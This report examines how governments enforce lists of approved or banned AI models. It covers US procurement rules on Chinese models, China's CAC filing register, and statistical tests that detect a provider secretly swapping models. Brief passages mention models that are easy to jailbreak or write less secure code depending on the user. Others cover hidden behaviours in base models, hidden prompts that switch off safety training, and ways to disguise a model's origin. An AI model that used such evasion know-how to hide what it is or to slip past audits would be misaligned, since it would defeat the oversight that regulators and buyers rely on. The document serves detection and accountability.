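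The preference for American systems and part of the disclosure duty survived. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that they must give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. This notice requirement is probably the most useful remaining provision for enforcing a list, because it makes an unannounced model substitution a breach of contract.

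GSA also made a narrow exception for open models. Contractors don't have to pass down the terms on foreign ownership and control for a "fully open" model, whose developer publishes its architecture, weights, code and training data. Publishing only the weights is not enough, and the developers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi do not publish their full training data. Qwen's exclusion changes little in practice for its developer, Alibaba, which never receives the government's data and is nobody's subcontractor. The terms fall on the American host, which can truthfully state that it is an American company under American law, but not that an American company trained the model.

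### Enforcement by declaration

Both the DeepSeek order and the GSA clause depend on companies telling the truth about their suppliers. Suppose an agency buys a drafting assistant from a prime contractor. The contractor licenses the software from a smaller firm, and that firm sends the text to a host's endpoint. When the agency asks which model the assistant uses, the contractor asks the firm, and the firm asks the host. Only the host can check which model its machines run, so the others have to rely on its answer.

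This costs the government very little, and officials can hold a company responsible at each step. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. That is a serious deterrent for a large company with other federal business, and most hosts have no reason to lie.

The rules work less well when companies don't know a model's origin. Under the supply-chain clause, a reasonable inquiry covers only information a company already has and need not include an audit. The GSA clause requires contractors to use "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, which they can show with the subcontractors' own signed statements. They must report a material violation within 72 hours of "actual knowledge", which is a weak requirement for a contractor that hasn't looked for one. If the host bought a fine-tuned model from a company that never named the base model,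 everyone in the chain can answer honestly and the agency can still end up using a DeepSeek model.

The chain also ends at the publisher of an open model. Nvidia told GSA during the summer's consultation that such a publisher could not fulfil the June draft's duties, so the draft would shut open models out of government contracts, according to FedScoop's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable. GSA largely accepted the point by attaching the duties to whoever handles the data, in line with the view of Nvidia's Bruce Andrews that "[o]bligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

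That principle is sensible for protecting data, but it suits a list of approved models less well, because the list concerns which weights are running. A host can keep every prompt encrypted and inside the United States while serving a model the government has refused to approve.

Both rules also leave some contractor uses of models uncovered. The GSA clause does not apply when a contractor uses a model only in its own back office, or when the model is incidental to what the government buys. The DeepSeek order covers tools that contractors use in the work, but only for one company's models. GSA kept the right to run automated tests of bias, truthfulness and safety on the models it buys. Such tests might reveal that a contractor had switched to a much worse model, but they were not designed to tell one good model from another.

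### Chinese models in American products

Outside government, Chinese models are now common in the American software business. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 60% of the token requests from America on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure comes from a report that two House committees published in November after a seven-month investigation. The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" use, because companies that run downloaded models on their own machines don't appear in OpenRouter's billing records. The figure may also overstate use, because companies that want only OpenAI's or Anthropic's models can buy from those developers directly, so OpenRouter's customers probably use open models more than American companies do in general.

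Price explains much of the demand for Chinese models. The committees estimate that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token when customers buy access from a provider. Customisation matters too. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility", since a company can fine-tune open weights on its own data. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that as of March, developers had published more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

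The best-known derivative in the United States is Composer 2, a coding model from Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Anysphere released it in March and said that it performed comparably to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company disclosed only later that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. The base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Before the disclosure, a customer with a policy against Chinese models could have bought Composer 2 in good faith, since an American company had trained, named and sold it.

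Airbnb used Qwen to build a customer-service agent, which its chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap". The company said that it ran most of its AI work on American models and used Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models. It said it treats their inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats, and checks model files against cryptographic hashes.

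A regulator with a list of approved models would want to run the same kind of hash check that DoorDash does. The check confirms that the file on DoorDash's servers is the one the company meant to install, unaltered. But DoorDash runs the check itself, against its own list, and a matching hash doesn't show how the model behaves.

### What the House committees proposed

The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a report on November 20. According to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese-developed models from government systems and federal contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The committees also want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on these models. The proposals would extend the restrictions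 on DeepSeek to every Chinese developer.

The difference would be large for contractors. An engineer who used Composer 2 to write code for a federal contract might put their employer in breach without knowing that it was built on Kimi. The rule would be hard to apply unless companies had to disclose their base models, and the Composer 2 launch suggests that they will not always do so voluntarily when they release a product.

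Uren finds the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy". The committees say the risks grow as Chinese models become more capable and that ordinary security evaluations might not detect the problems. Uren points out that this is probably true of AI systems from any country. The Manhattan Institute offers somewhat firmer evidence, citing independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier than American ones to jailbreak or hijack, and in which several wrote less secure code depending on who the user was.

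### When a fine-tuned model still counts as the original

The rules and proposals differ in how they treat derived models, partly because they use different words for the connection to the original. The table applies their wording to four cases. Its entries are interpretations, since no court or agency has ruled on most of them.

| Case | DHS order | GSA draft of March | GSA clause now in force | House proposal |
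|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own online service | Prohibits | Prohibits | Disfavours, and its limits on where data may go make use unlikely | Prohibits |
| DeepSeek's weights on an American server | Probably prohibits | Prohibits | Disfavours | Prohibits |
| An American product fine-tuned from DeepSeek | Requires removal | Prohibits | Perhaps disfavours | Unclear |
| Composer 2, fine-tuned from Kimi | Does not cover | Prohibits | Perhaps disfavours | Unclear |

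The two unclear entries depend on whether a Chinese model is still "PRC-developed" after an American company has fine-tuned it. Moonshot did the original training for Composer 2, and Anysphere changed the result enough to sell it as something new. A regulator could set a threshold, for example by treating a derivative as a new model once its developer has used a third as much computing as the original training took. But only the developer knows how much it used. And if the concern is a hidden behaviour in the base model, the amount of later computing does not show whether the behaviour is still there.

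Another approach is to look at descent directly, by comparing the two sets of weights. The file hash is no use for this, because fine-tuning changes it, but the weights themselves usually stay close to where they started. An inspector can treat the weights of one layer as a long list of numbers, a for the base model and b for the suspected derivative, and calculate their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

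The result is 1 when the two lists are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated. If fine-tuning adds a change 5% as large as the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the similarity is 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999. Two unrelated layers of 16 million random numbers would typically score within about 1/√16,000,000, or 0.00025, of zero. Even a change as large as the original weights would leave a similarity of 0.71, so heavy fine-tuning doesn't hide the connection.

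A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could reorder the neurons in each layer and adjust the next layer to match. The model would give the same answers, but comparing the weights position by position would fail. The inspector would have to find the matching order, which is more work but usually possible if the neurons have not changed much. High similarity also doesn't show which model came first or whether both came from a third, though publication dates normally settle that.

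Comparing weights can't detect distillation. A model trained from scratch on Kimi's answers may behave like Kimi in some ways, but its weights would look unrelated. A rule that reaches products "developed using" a banned model covers this case in principle, but an investigator would need the training records to detect it.

The greater obstacle is getting the weights. Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, but Anysphere keeps Composer 2 private. Letson and colleagues note that GSA's June draft did not require contractors to disclose their model weights. Comparing the weights would require a right of inspection, or a trusted third party that could make the comparison and report only the result. Without the weights, an inspector would have to infer descent from the product's answers, which is weaker evidence.

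Bans and approvals should also apply differently to derivative models. It is reasonable to treat a derivative of a banned model with suspicion until someone has tested it, but a derivative of an approved model should not inherit the approval, since a little fine-tuning can break a model's safety training. A government that approved Kimi K2.5 would know little about its derivative Composer 2, and one that banned Kimi K2.5 still would not know whether Composer 2 was dangerous.

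### Making the host answerable

The publisher of an open Chinese model is out of reach of US regulators, so the alternative is to hold the American company that runs it responsible. The GSA clause already makes a contractor responsible for meeting its terms even when the contractor doesn't control the underlying model. If GSA ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. A general law could go further and require any company that hosts a Chinese model in the United States to guarantee the model's security and pay for the harm if the guarantee failed.

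Hosts are a good target for enforcement in several ways. They are easier to find than their millions of users, have assets in the United States, and know which weights they have loaded. Airbnb's policy is to use Chinese models only through approved American providers, which shows that some large customers already rely on the host to make a model safe to use.

Palantir objected to much milder duties than these, telling GSA that it was "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that a platform provider should answer for models it has no control over. That overstates the case a little, because a host can promise that the model file matches the published hash, that prompts stay in the United States, and that the file format holds only numbers and cannot carry executable code. It can also keep its safety filters on.

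A host cannot promise that a model's weights contain no hidden behaviour, because nobody has a test that could show this. The House committees warned that ordinary evaluations might miss such problems. A law limited to what a host controls would be fairer and easier to enforce, but it would do little about the risk that worries the committees most.

Liability would also probably lead many hosts to drop Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute notes that competition among hosts pushes the price of open models toward the cost of computing, which leaves little margin to pay for insurance. The law would then work as a ban, though no one would have to defend it as one. Some customers would move to American models, and others would run the weights themselves or use hosts abroad. The committees' evidence suggests that self-hosted use is already considerable, and a law on hosts would not cover it.

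Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that an outright ban on Chinese open models could conflict with the First Amendment because the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security thought the administration might also worry about harming start-ups that depend on them. Both preferred procurement rules that discourage government suppliers from using Chinese AI, along with published findings about the security risks. The administration has been cautious about open models so far, and its August framework does not apply to models once developers have released their weights.

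Other proposals aim to reduce demand for banned models. The committees recommended a national American open-weight initiative with public computing power and shared testing facilities, which Uren considers the best idea in the report. The Manhattan Institute would protect leading American laboratories from antitrust law if they released capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, so that they could cooperate on security. Neither plan would help a regulator identify which model a host is running, but fewer hosts would have a reason to run a banned model if an approved one cost about the same.

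Political pressure may change companies' behaviour before any of these rules exist. Anysphere told the committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Anysphere in August, has more to lose from using Kimi than most American companies because it is a large federal contractor, and it needs Kimi less because it develops its own Grok models.

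## China's register of approved generative AI services

Since April 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, or 国家网信办), the national internet regulator, has published a list of the generative AI services whose filings it has accepted. Companies must file any generative AI service that could influence public opinion. By October 31, 2026, the CAC had accepted 1,245 services, and its local offices had registered another 955 applications built on filed models. The US rules name models to avoid or prefer, but no American agency publishes a list of the models that companies may offer.

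### What a service must pass

In July 2023, the CAC (国家网信办) and six other agencies issued the register's legal basis, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), usually translated as the Interim Measures. The measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. 解 and 赵 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a company is also a provider if it offers a model through an API, the interface that lets other software send the model requests. An inference provider can therefore have its own duties, in addition to those of the apps that use it.

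Article 17 adds two duties for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any consumer chatbot. The company must carry out a security assessment, and must file with the regulator and report later changes. 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a city government's guide for companies, describes the process for a large model. The company applies to its provincial cyberspace office, which passes the file to the CAC, and the CAC publishes a filing number. Companies in Beijing had filed 216 models by February 2026, and officials there said they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

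The assessment covers a model's training data and its answers. The 2024 technical requirements, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, name more than 30 risks, including algorithmic bias, leaks of personal data and unacceptable answers about China's political system. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The final national standard, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, gives more detail on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the training data.

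A model can pass this test with 100 bad answers in 1,000. A different model substituted later can pass too, so a passing score is weak evidence of which model is running.

### The published lists

The first list appeared on April 2, 2024. Each entry gave the model's name, the company that filed it, its territory and a registration number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024). An entry contains no hash of the weights, so it doesn't identify a particular file.

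The totals have grown quickly since. The table combines figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Mondaq's legal analysis *企业AI备案了吗？*, ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), and the regulator's latest notice, 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

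| Date | Services filed with the CAC | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| April 30, 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These are counts of services, not of models or companies, since one developer can file several services, as ABC Color notes. The CAC has also begun accepting filings for models that run on phones instead of in data centres. On September 23 it announced three, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, according to etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026).

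### Registration for applications

A company that only calls another company's filed model goes through a lighter procedure called registration at the local cyberspace office. Registration builds on the model's filing, so the office mainly asks who operates the application, which model it calls, what it offers, and how the operator will handle unsafe content. Shanghai's office had registered 264 services by November 9, according to 财联社's *上海：新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

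The CAC's notice also requires operators of applications already on the market to state the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's details page. No US rule requires this public disclosure, and buyers of Composer 2 lacked this information at its launch.

Suppose a tutoring app in Shanghai calls one of Alibaba's filed Qwen models. The operator reports this to the Shanghai office, receives a number, and prints the model's name and number on the app's details page. Anyone can look up the number and confirm that Alibaba filed a service under that name. But the lookup only compares one declaration with another and does not examine the app's traffic. If the operator later sends half of its students' questions to a cheaper, unfiled model, the details page and both lists will not change.

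Alibaba knows how many tokens the app's account buys, so it could notice if the app had a million active students but bought very few tokens. In that case, the app must be getting its answers somewhere else. The Interim Measures require providers to give inspectors technical and data support, so an official could ask for the figures. There is no public sign that any office has done this.

### How officials enforce the register

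Much of the enforcement happens through platforms. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT because they lacked the permits needed to operate in China. According to 解 and 赵, the store cited earlier rules on synthetic media.

In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against misuse of AI, and unfiled models were among the targets of its first phase. Officials dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in that phase, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*. In Shanghai, the local office told 15 platforms, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and PDD, to remove unfiled AI products and face-swapping and voice-cloning tools (Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*). The platforms had taken down about 2,700 AI agents by June, according to TechNode's *Shanghai cracks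 down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025).

Failure to file or register was first on the list of seven problems for the opening phase of the 2026 campaign, which also included weak safety management of open-source models, according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. On July 6 the CAC announced that officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents (新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026)). The article adds that Huawei now checks filing and AI-content labels when it reviews apps for its store. Beijing's office combined platforms' own checks with routine patrols, technical screening and tips from the public. A second phase, aimed at harmful content, removed or penalised another 2,400 apps (OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026)).

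These totals mix several offences, and the CAC has not said how many of the 14,000 products were simply unregistered. The register's growth is better evidence that the campaign worked. Local offices registered about 24 applications a month between January and April 2026, and about 71 a month in the six months after that. National filings roughly doubled, from 30 a month to 63. The Chinese market was booming at the same time, so the campaign cannot explain all of this growth.

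Individual penalties tend to be mild. Mondaq describes a company that put a filed model's API into its own product and assumed the developer's filing covered it. Local inspectors disagreed and told the company to complete the procedure. 許 reports in *未落實AI生成內容標識規定 國家網信辦處罰剪映、貓箱和即夢AI* that on April 28, 2026, the CAC had its local offices summon and warn the operators of the video editor Jianying, the chat app Maoxiang and the image generator Jimeng AI for poor labelling of AI-generated content, and order them to correct their services. For a small company, removal from an app store is probably worse than any of these penalties.

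Many operators are still not on the register. On December 6 the Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau published the results of a year of inspections, which found that many companies selling applications to the public still believe the developer's filing is enough, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026).

### Does anyone test which model answers?

No public evidence shows that the CAC, the police or any local office tests which model answers a service's users. The descriptions of enforcement cover matters such as whether a service has a number, labels its output or produces banned content. Beijing's "technical screening" and Guangdong's "technical patrols" could include such a test, but the CAC doesn't mention one in its account of them.

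The police inspections are the most informative case because they covered services already on the register. Inspectors looked at passwords, access controls, leaks of system prompts, training data and privacy policies. More than 60% of the companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data, and more than 200 services had not undergone the cybersecurity grading that Chinese law requires. The bureau also complained that most operators concentrate on making the model "say fewer wrong things" and lack verifiable control over its output. It did not report whether the models in use were the ones the companies had filed.

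That finding on training data should also lower confidence in the declarations about models. Training data is one of the main subjects of the security assessment, yet most of the inspected companies still had problems with it after their services had been accepted. A company can have data problems without having made a false statement to the regulator, but these problems suggest that the assessment receives little checking afterwards. The bureau called filing "an admission procedure, not proof of safety".

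### Updates and fine-tuning

A company can change the weights behind a service several times a year while keeping the service's name. The Interim Measures require it to report changes to its filing, and the 2024 technical requirements call for it to repeat the security assessment after an important update. Neither document defines how large an update must be for these provisions to apply.

In its latest notice, which covers September and October, the CAC recorded a change to one of the more than 1,100 filings on the list. Chinese developers release new versions every few months, so many of those services must have changed models in that time. Some developers may have filed the new version as a new service, which would put it among the 133 additions. Others may have judged the update too small to report, or not thought to report it. CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the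 stricter parts of the standard, given "the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese companies.

The US order on DeepSeek left open when a derivative, such as a fine-tuned version, becomes a different model. Chinese practice gives a partial answer, according to Mondaq. Writing prompts, connecting a document library or fixing an output format does not change the filed model. Substantial training or restructuring can produce an independent model that the company controls, and the company then probably has to file it. The relevant factors are whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed, who controls it, and who answers for the output. No official text sets a threshold for how much fine-tuning makes a model independent.

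| What a company does | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Calls a filed model, unchanged, in a public app | Local registration |
| Runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers for the public | National filing |
| Fine-tunes a filed model into one it controls, for the public | Probably national filing |
| Runs any model for its own staff only | Neither |

A heavily fine-tuned copy therefore does not automatically inherit the original's approval, but the system depends on engineers describing their changes honestly. Mondaq warns companies not to present an independent model as a simple API call, which would get them the lighter procedure. An inspector who has only the registration form can't tell the two apart.

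### Business and internal use

The Interim Measures do not apply to companies, universities or public bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A bank can give an unfiled model to all its employees, although it still has to follow the laws on personal data and trade secrets. Software sold to other businesses is harder to classify. If a firm builds a writing assistant into its online product and customers use it directly, the firm is probably a provider and needs at least a registration.

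Under the exemption, a cloud company can lawfully run unfiled models for its customers' internal use on the same machines that serve filed models to the public. Finding an unfiled model on a server therefore does not show a violation. An inspector would have to trace who receives the model's output, and the CAC's lists would not help with that.

### Who may offer a service, and what it runs

Supporters of the Chinese approach can point out that it doesn't need to identify models from their answers. A public service must reach users through an app store, a website, a cloud host or a large platform, and the authorities know all of these companies and can order them to drop it. An operator who cheats risks losing the whole business to save some money on computing. Even rare inspections may be enough to keep most established companies honest, though they do little about services that avoid the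 platforms, such as those that unofficially resell foreign models to users in China.

The argument against this system is that its powers all apply to the operator. Huawei can refuse an app that has no number, but an app with a valid number passes the check whatever model it uses. Inspectors found thousands of products to remove because missing numbers and banned content are visible from outside, but a registered app that quietly changes models shows neither. No published penalty from 2025 or 2026 concerns a service that answered with a model other than the one it declared. Substitution may be rare in China, but it is at least as likely that nobody is looking for it, since the authorities have not described any test for it.

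Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters depends on what the list is for. The CAC's main concern is what services say to the public. If an operator swaps one filed model for another that also avoids forbidden topics, the change matters little to the regulator, and if the new model breaks the content rules, users and patrols may well notice. It is therefore reasonable for the CAC to focus on operators and output. The June order against Fable 5 concerned hacking abilities instead. A provider could serve a model with those abilities under another model's name, and a content inspector might never find anything objectionable in its output.

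## Identifying a model from its answers alone

The simplest way to check which model a provider serves under an approved name is for an auditor to open an ordinary account, send prompts, and analyze the answers. This requires no inspection or help from the provider. A few hundred requests are usually enough to tell unrelated models apart. The method is much less reliable for closely related models, such as two releases of one model or a model and its quantized copy. It also tends to wrongly flag honest providers that run the approved model with unusual settings.

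A test's false-alarm rate is the share of honest endpoints it flags, and its power is the share of substituting endpoints it catches. Researchers usually compare tests by their power at a 5% false-alarm rate, because a test could catch every substitution by flagging every endpoint.

### Asking the model and recognising its style

Asking a model its name is unreliable partly because a hidden instruction can change the reply, though such instructions don't always work. When Cai and colleagues told models to present themselves as Meta's, one occasionally replied that Mistral AI had trained it. Such a reply is useful to an auditor, but getting the expected name is only weak evidence that the provider is running that model.

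An auditor can instead train a smaller model to identify candidate models by their style, using many answers from each, labeled by source. In earlier research, such classifiers were about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in one series. Cai and colleagues tested whether the method could detect quantization by training four kinds of classifier to separate a Llama, a Gemma, a Mistral and a Qwen model from their 8-bit copies. With 10,000 training answers from each version, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about the same as random guessing.

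One-word answers are easier to analyse, because an auditor can simply count them. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, profiled 94 models on 96 questions such as "Name a smell" and "Name a poet", mostly with eight answers to each. Models agree on many of these questions, and the exceptions give them away. A model that says "petrichor" where most say "lavender" tends to say it again. Parikh scores every profiled model m against the suspect endpoint's answers and picks the highest:

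score(m) = Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1 V)]

The sum runs over the suspect's answers. For each answer, n is how often m gave it to that question, N is how often m answered the question at all, and V is one more than the number of different answers from all models. If V is 20, a model that gave "petrichor" six times out of eight gets 6.1/10, or 0.61. A model that never gave it in eight answers gets 0.1/10, or 0.01. A single "petrichor" from the suspect favours the first model by a factor of 61.

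The method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time from forty answers and 28.1% of the time from five. Guessing would succeed 1.1% of the time. Its profiles come from running endpoints, not weights, so it covers closed models too. A system prompt as plain as "You are Ava, a friendly assistant" reduced accuracy by 9 to 16 points. The method can only choose among models it knows, so it matches an unfamiliar model to its nearest relative. This is a problem for enforcing a list, because a banned model that nobody has profiled could be identified as an approved relative.

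*One Token Is Enough* uses the same idea to check whether a model is the one it is claimed to be. Its tests include requests for random numbers, letters, colours and coin flips in four languages, and they cover 165 models. At the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, both rates are 7.3%, or 10.6% with about 120 one-word requests.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin, who also ask for random digits and coin flips, estimate how much traffic a provider diverts. They call an answer a "tell" if it looks unlike the claimed model's usual output. Let a be the rate of tells from the claimed model, q the rate from the substitute, and f the rate at the suspect endpoint. The diverted share is then

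ε = (f − a) / (q − a).

If telltale features appear in 2% of the approved model's answers, 60% of the substitute's and 20% of the endpoint's, then about 31% of requests are being diverted to the substitute. This estimate requires answers from the substitute, so the auditor has to guess which model it might be. Among pairs of models that differ clearly enough, one test detected 30% diversion 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

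Profiles can also hint at which undisclosed model a derivative was built on, which the US rules on Chinese models leave suppliers to declare. The company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model and has not named a base. Parikh found that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match, and *One Token Is Enough* found the same pair. The two models answer alike, but Parikh points out that this doesn't prove one was built on the other.

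### Comparing two sets of answers

A regulator with a list often has a narrower question, which is whether an endpoint serves the one model it names. To answer it, the auditor can compare the endpoint with a reference copy, a trusted copy of the approved weights that the auditor runs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard problem in statistics: do two samples come from the same distribution? The auditor sends the same prompts to both and measures the distance between the two sets of answers with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

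MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the reference copy, z and z′ are two answers from the endpoint, E is the average over such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple k that counts the positions where both answers have the same token. If the models are identical, an endpoint answer is on average as similar to a reference answer as two reference answers are to each other, so the terms cancel out.

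Suppose the reference copy produces "The cat sat down" and "The cat lay down", and the endpoint produces "A dog sat down" and "A dog ran down". The two reference answers agree in three positions, and so do the two endpoint answers. The four pairs with one answer from each set agree in two, one, one and one positions, an average of 1.25. The MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 1.25 = 3.5.

To judge whether 3.5 is large, the auditor runs a permutation test, which pools all the answers and then repeatedly deals them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD. The p-value is the share of random deals that score at least as high as the real split, and the auditor flags the endpoint if that share is below 0.05. In the example, the four answers can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, and the two besides the real split score −1 and −2.5. The real split scores highest, but that would happen by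 chance one time in three, so an audit needs many more answers.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights, but few regulators would object to that difference. It usually detected fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It easily detected swaps between unrelated models, but its power was only about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

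Gao and colleagues found the test strong against 8-bit copies on average, but Cai and colleagues got worse results. On smaller models, the test's power against 8-bit copies stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the rate at which it would flag an honest provider. Power was higher on larger models, but it fell to about 0.05 there too when a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy and the rest from the original. The two studies are hard to reconcile, so a regulator should measure the test's power on the model in question before relying on it.

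### Ranking each answer

Gao and colleagues' method needs several answers to each prompt. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only one from the endpoint, plus 100 from the reference copy. To score an answer, the auditor ranks each of its tokens among the possible next tokens by probability under the reference copy, then averages the logarithms of the ranks. The endpoint's answer gets a percentile based on how many of the 100 reference answers score lower. If 30 do, its percentile is 0.30. Ties are broken at random.

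If the endpoint runs the same model, its answers are as likely to fall at one percentile as at any other, and over 100 prompts the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

where n is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest percentile. For an honest endpoint, ω² averages about 0.17 and exceeds 0.46 in roughly 5% of audits. If the percentiles avoided the bottom fifth of the range and spread evenly over the rest, ω² would be about 1.33 with 100 prompts, and the auditor would flag the endpoint.

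Zhu and colleagues report statistical power averaged over every substitution rate from 0 to 100%. Against a 4-bit copy of a Gemma model, their rank test scored 0.39 and the MMD test 0.21. Both scored below 0.1 against 8-bit copies of the Gemma model and a Mistral model, which is close to no detection. The rank test scored much higher, 0.86 to 0.90, when the provider had added a hidden prompt that switched off the model's safety training. This is encouraging because a regulator should worry far more about that change than about 8-bit weights.

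The rank test is also less sensitive to formatting differences. One hosting service left out the space at the start of each answer, and the MMD test, which compares answers position by position, flagged the service every time. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test flagged it 21% of the time, about as often as the rank test had before the change.

### Counting the odd answers

A provider that diverts a tenth of its traffic to another model leaves most answers unchanged but changes a few a great deal. If an honest provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor expected, all its answers become slightly more surprising. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on this difference.

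The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts, collects one answer to each, and runs every answer through the reference copy, which gives the probability of each possible token at each position. A token's surprisal is its log-probability with the sign reversed, which in the example of Australia's capital is 0.105 for "Canberra", 2.53 for "Sydney" and 3.91 for "Melbourne". The expected surprisal is the average weighted by probability, which is 0.375, and the variance is 0.686. An answer's score adds up the excess over all its tokens and divides by the standard deviation:

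z = Σ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of the token at position t, Hₜ is the expected surprisal there, and σₜ² is the variance. An answer consisting only of "Canberra" scores −0.33, and one consisting only of "Melbourne" scores 4.3. One word is too little to go on, because the approved model itself would say "Melbourne" 2% of the time. In longer answers chance evens out. If the claimed model wrote them at the temperature the auditor assumes, z follows something close to a bell curve, and only about one answer in 740 should score above 3.

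The auditor usually doesn't know the temperature, so the next step is to estimate it. Raising the assumed temperature makes unlikely tokens less surprising and lowers the scores. Mei and colleagues calculate the scores at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80 and keep the temperature at which the scores add up to nearly zero. This removes any shift that affects the whole batch, including some unrelated to temperature. The usual statistical method, maximum likelihood, gives more weight to answers with more variable surprisal. Using it instead reduced the test's power by 0.63 in one setting.

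Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares the count with a threshold. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model under 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use, with different temperatures, sampling cut-offs, repetition penalties, system prompts and precisions. For each configuration, they found the count that 95% of simulated honest audits did not exceed. The threshold was the highest of these counts, between 5 and 8 answers in 200. If a provider diverts 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, so typically a quarter to two-fifths of those must score above 3 before the auditor flags the endpoint.

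Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 honest endpoints serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B. They used 143,955 responses, including those from substitute models. The short answers had at most 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature, while the long ones had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default settings. The main substitute for Qwen was its previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, and the main substitute for Gemma was a smaller relative, Gemma-4-26B.

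| Claimed model and answers | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint | Power at 10% substitution, 200 requests | Power at 10% substitution, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 0.035 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, long | 0.002 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Gemma, short | 0.003 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma, long | 0.069 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

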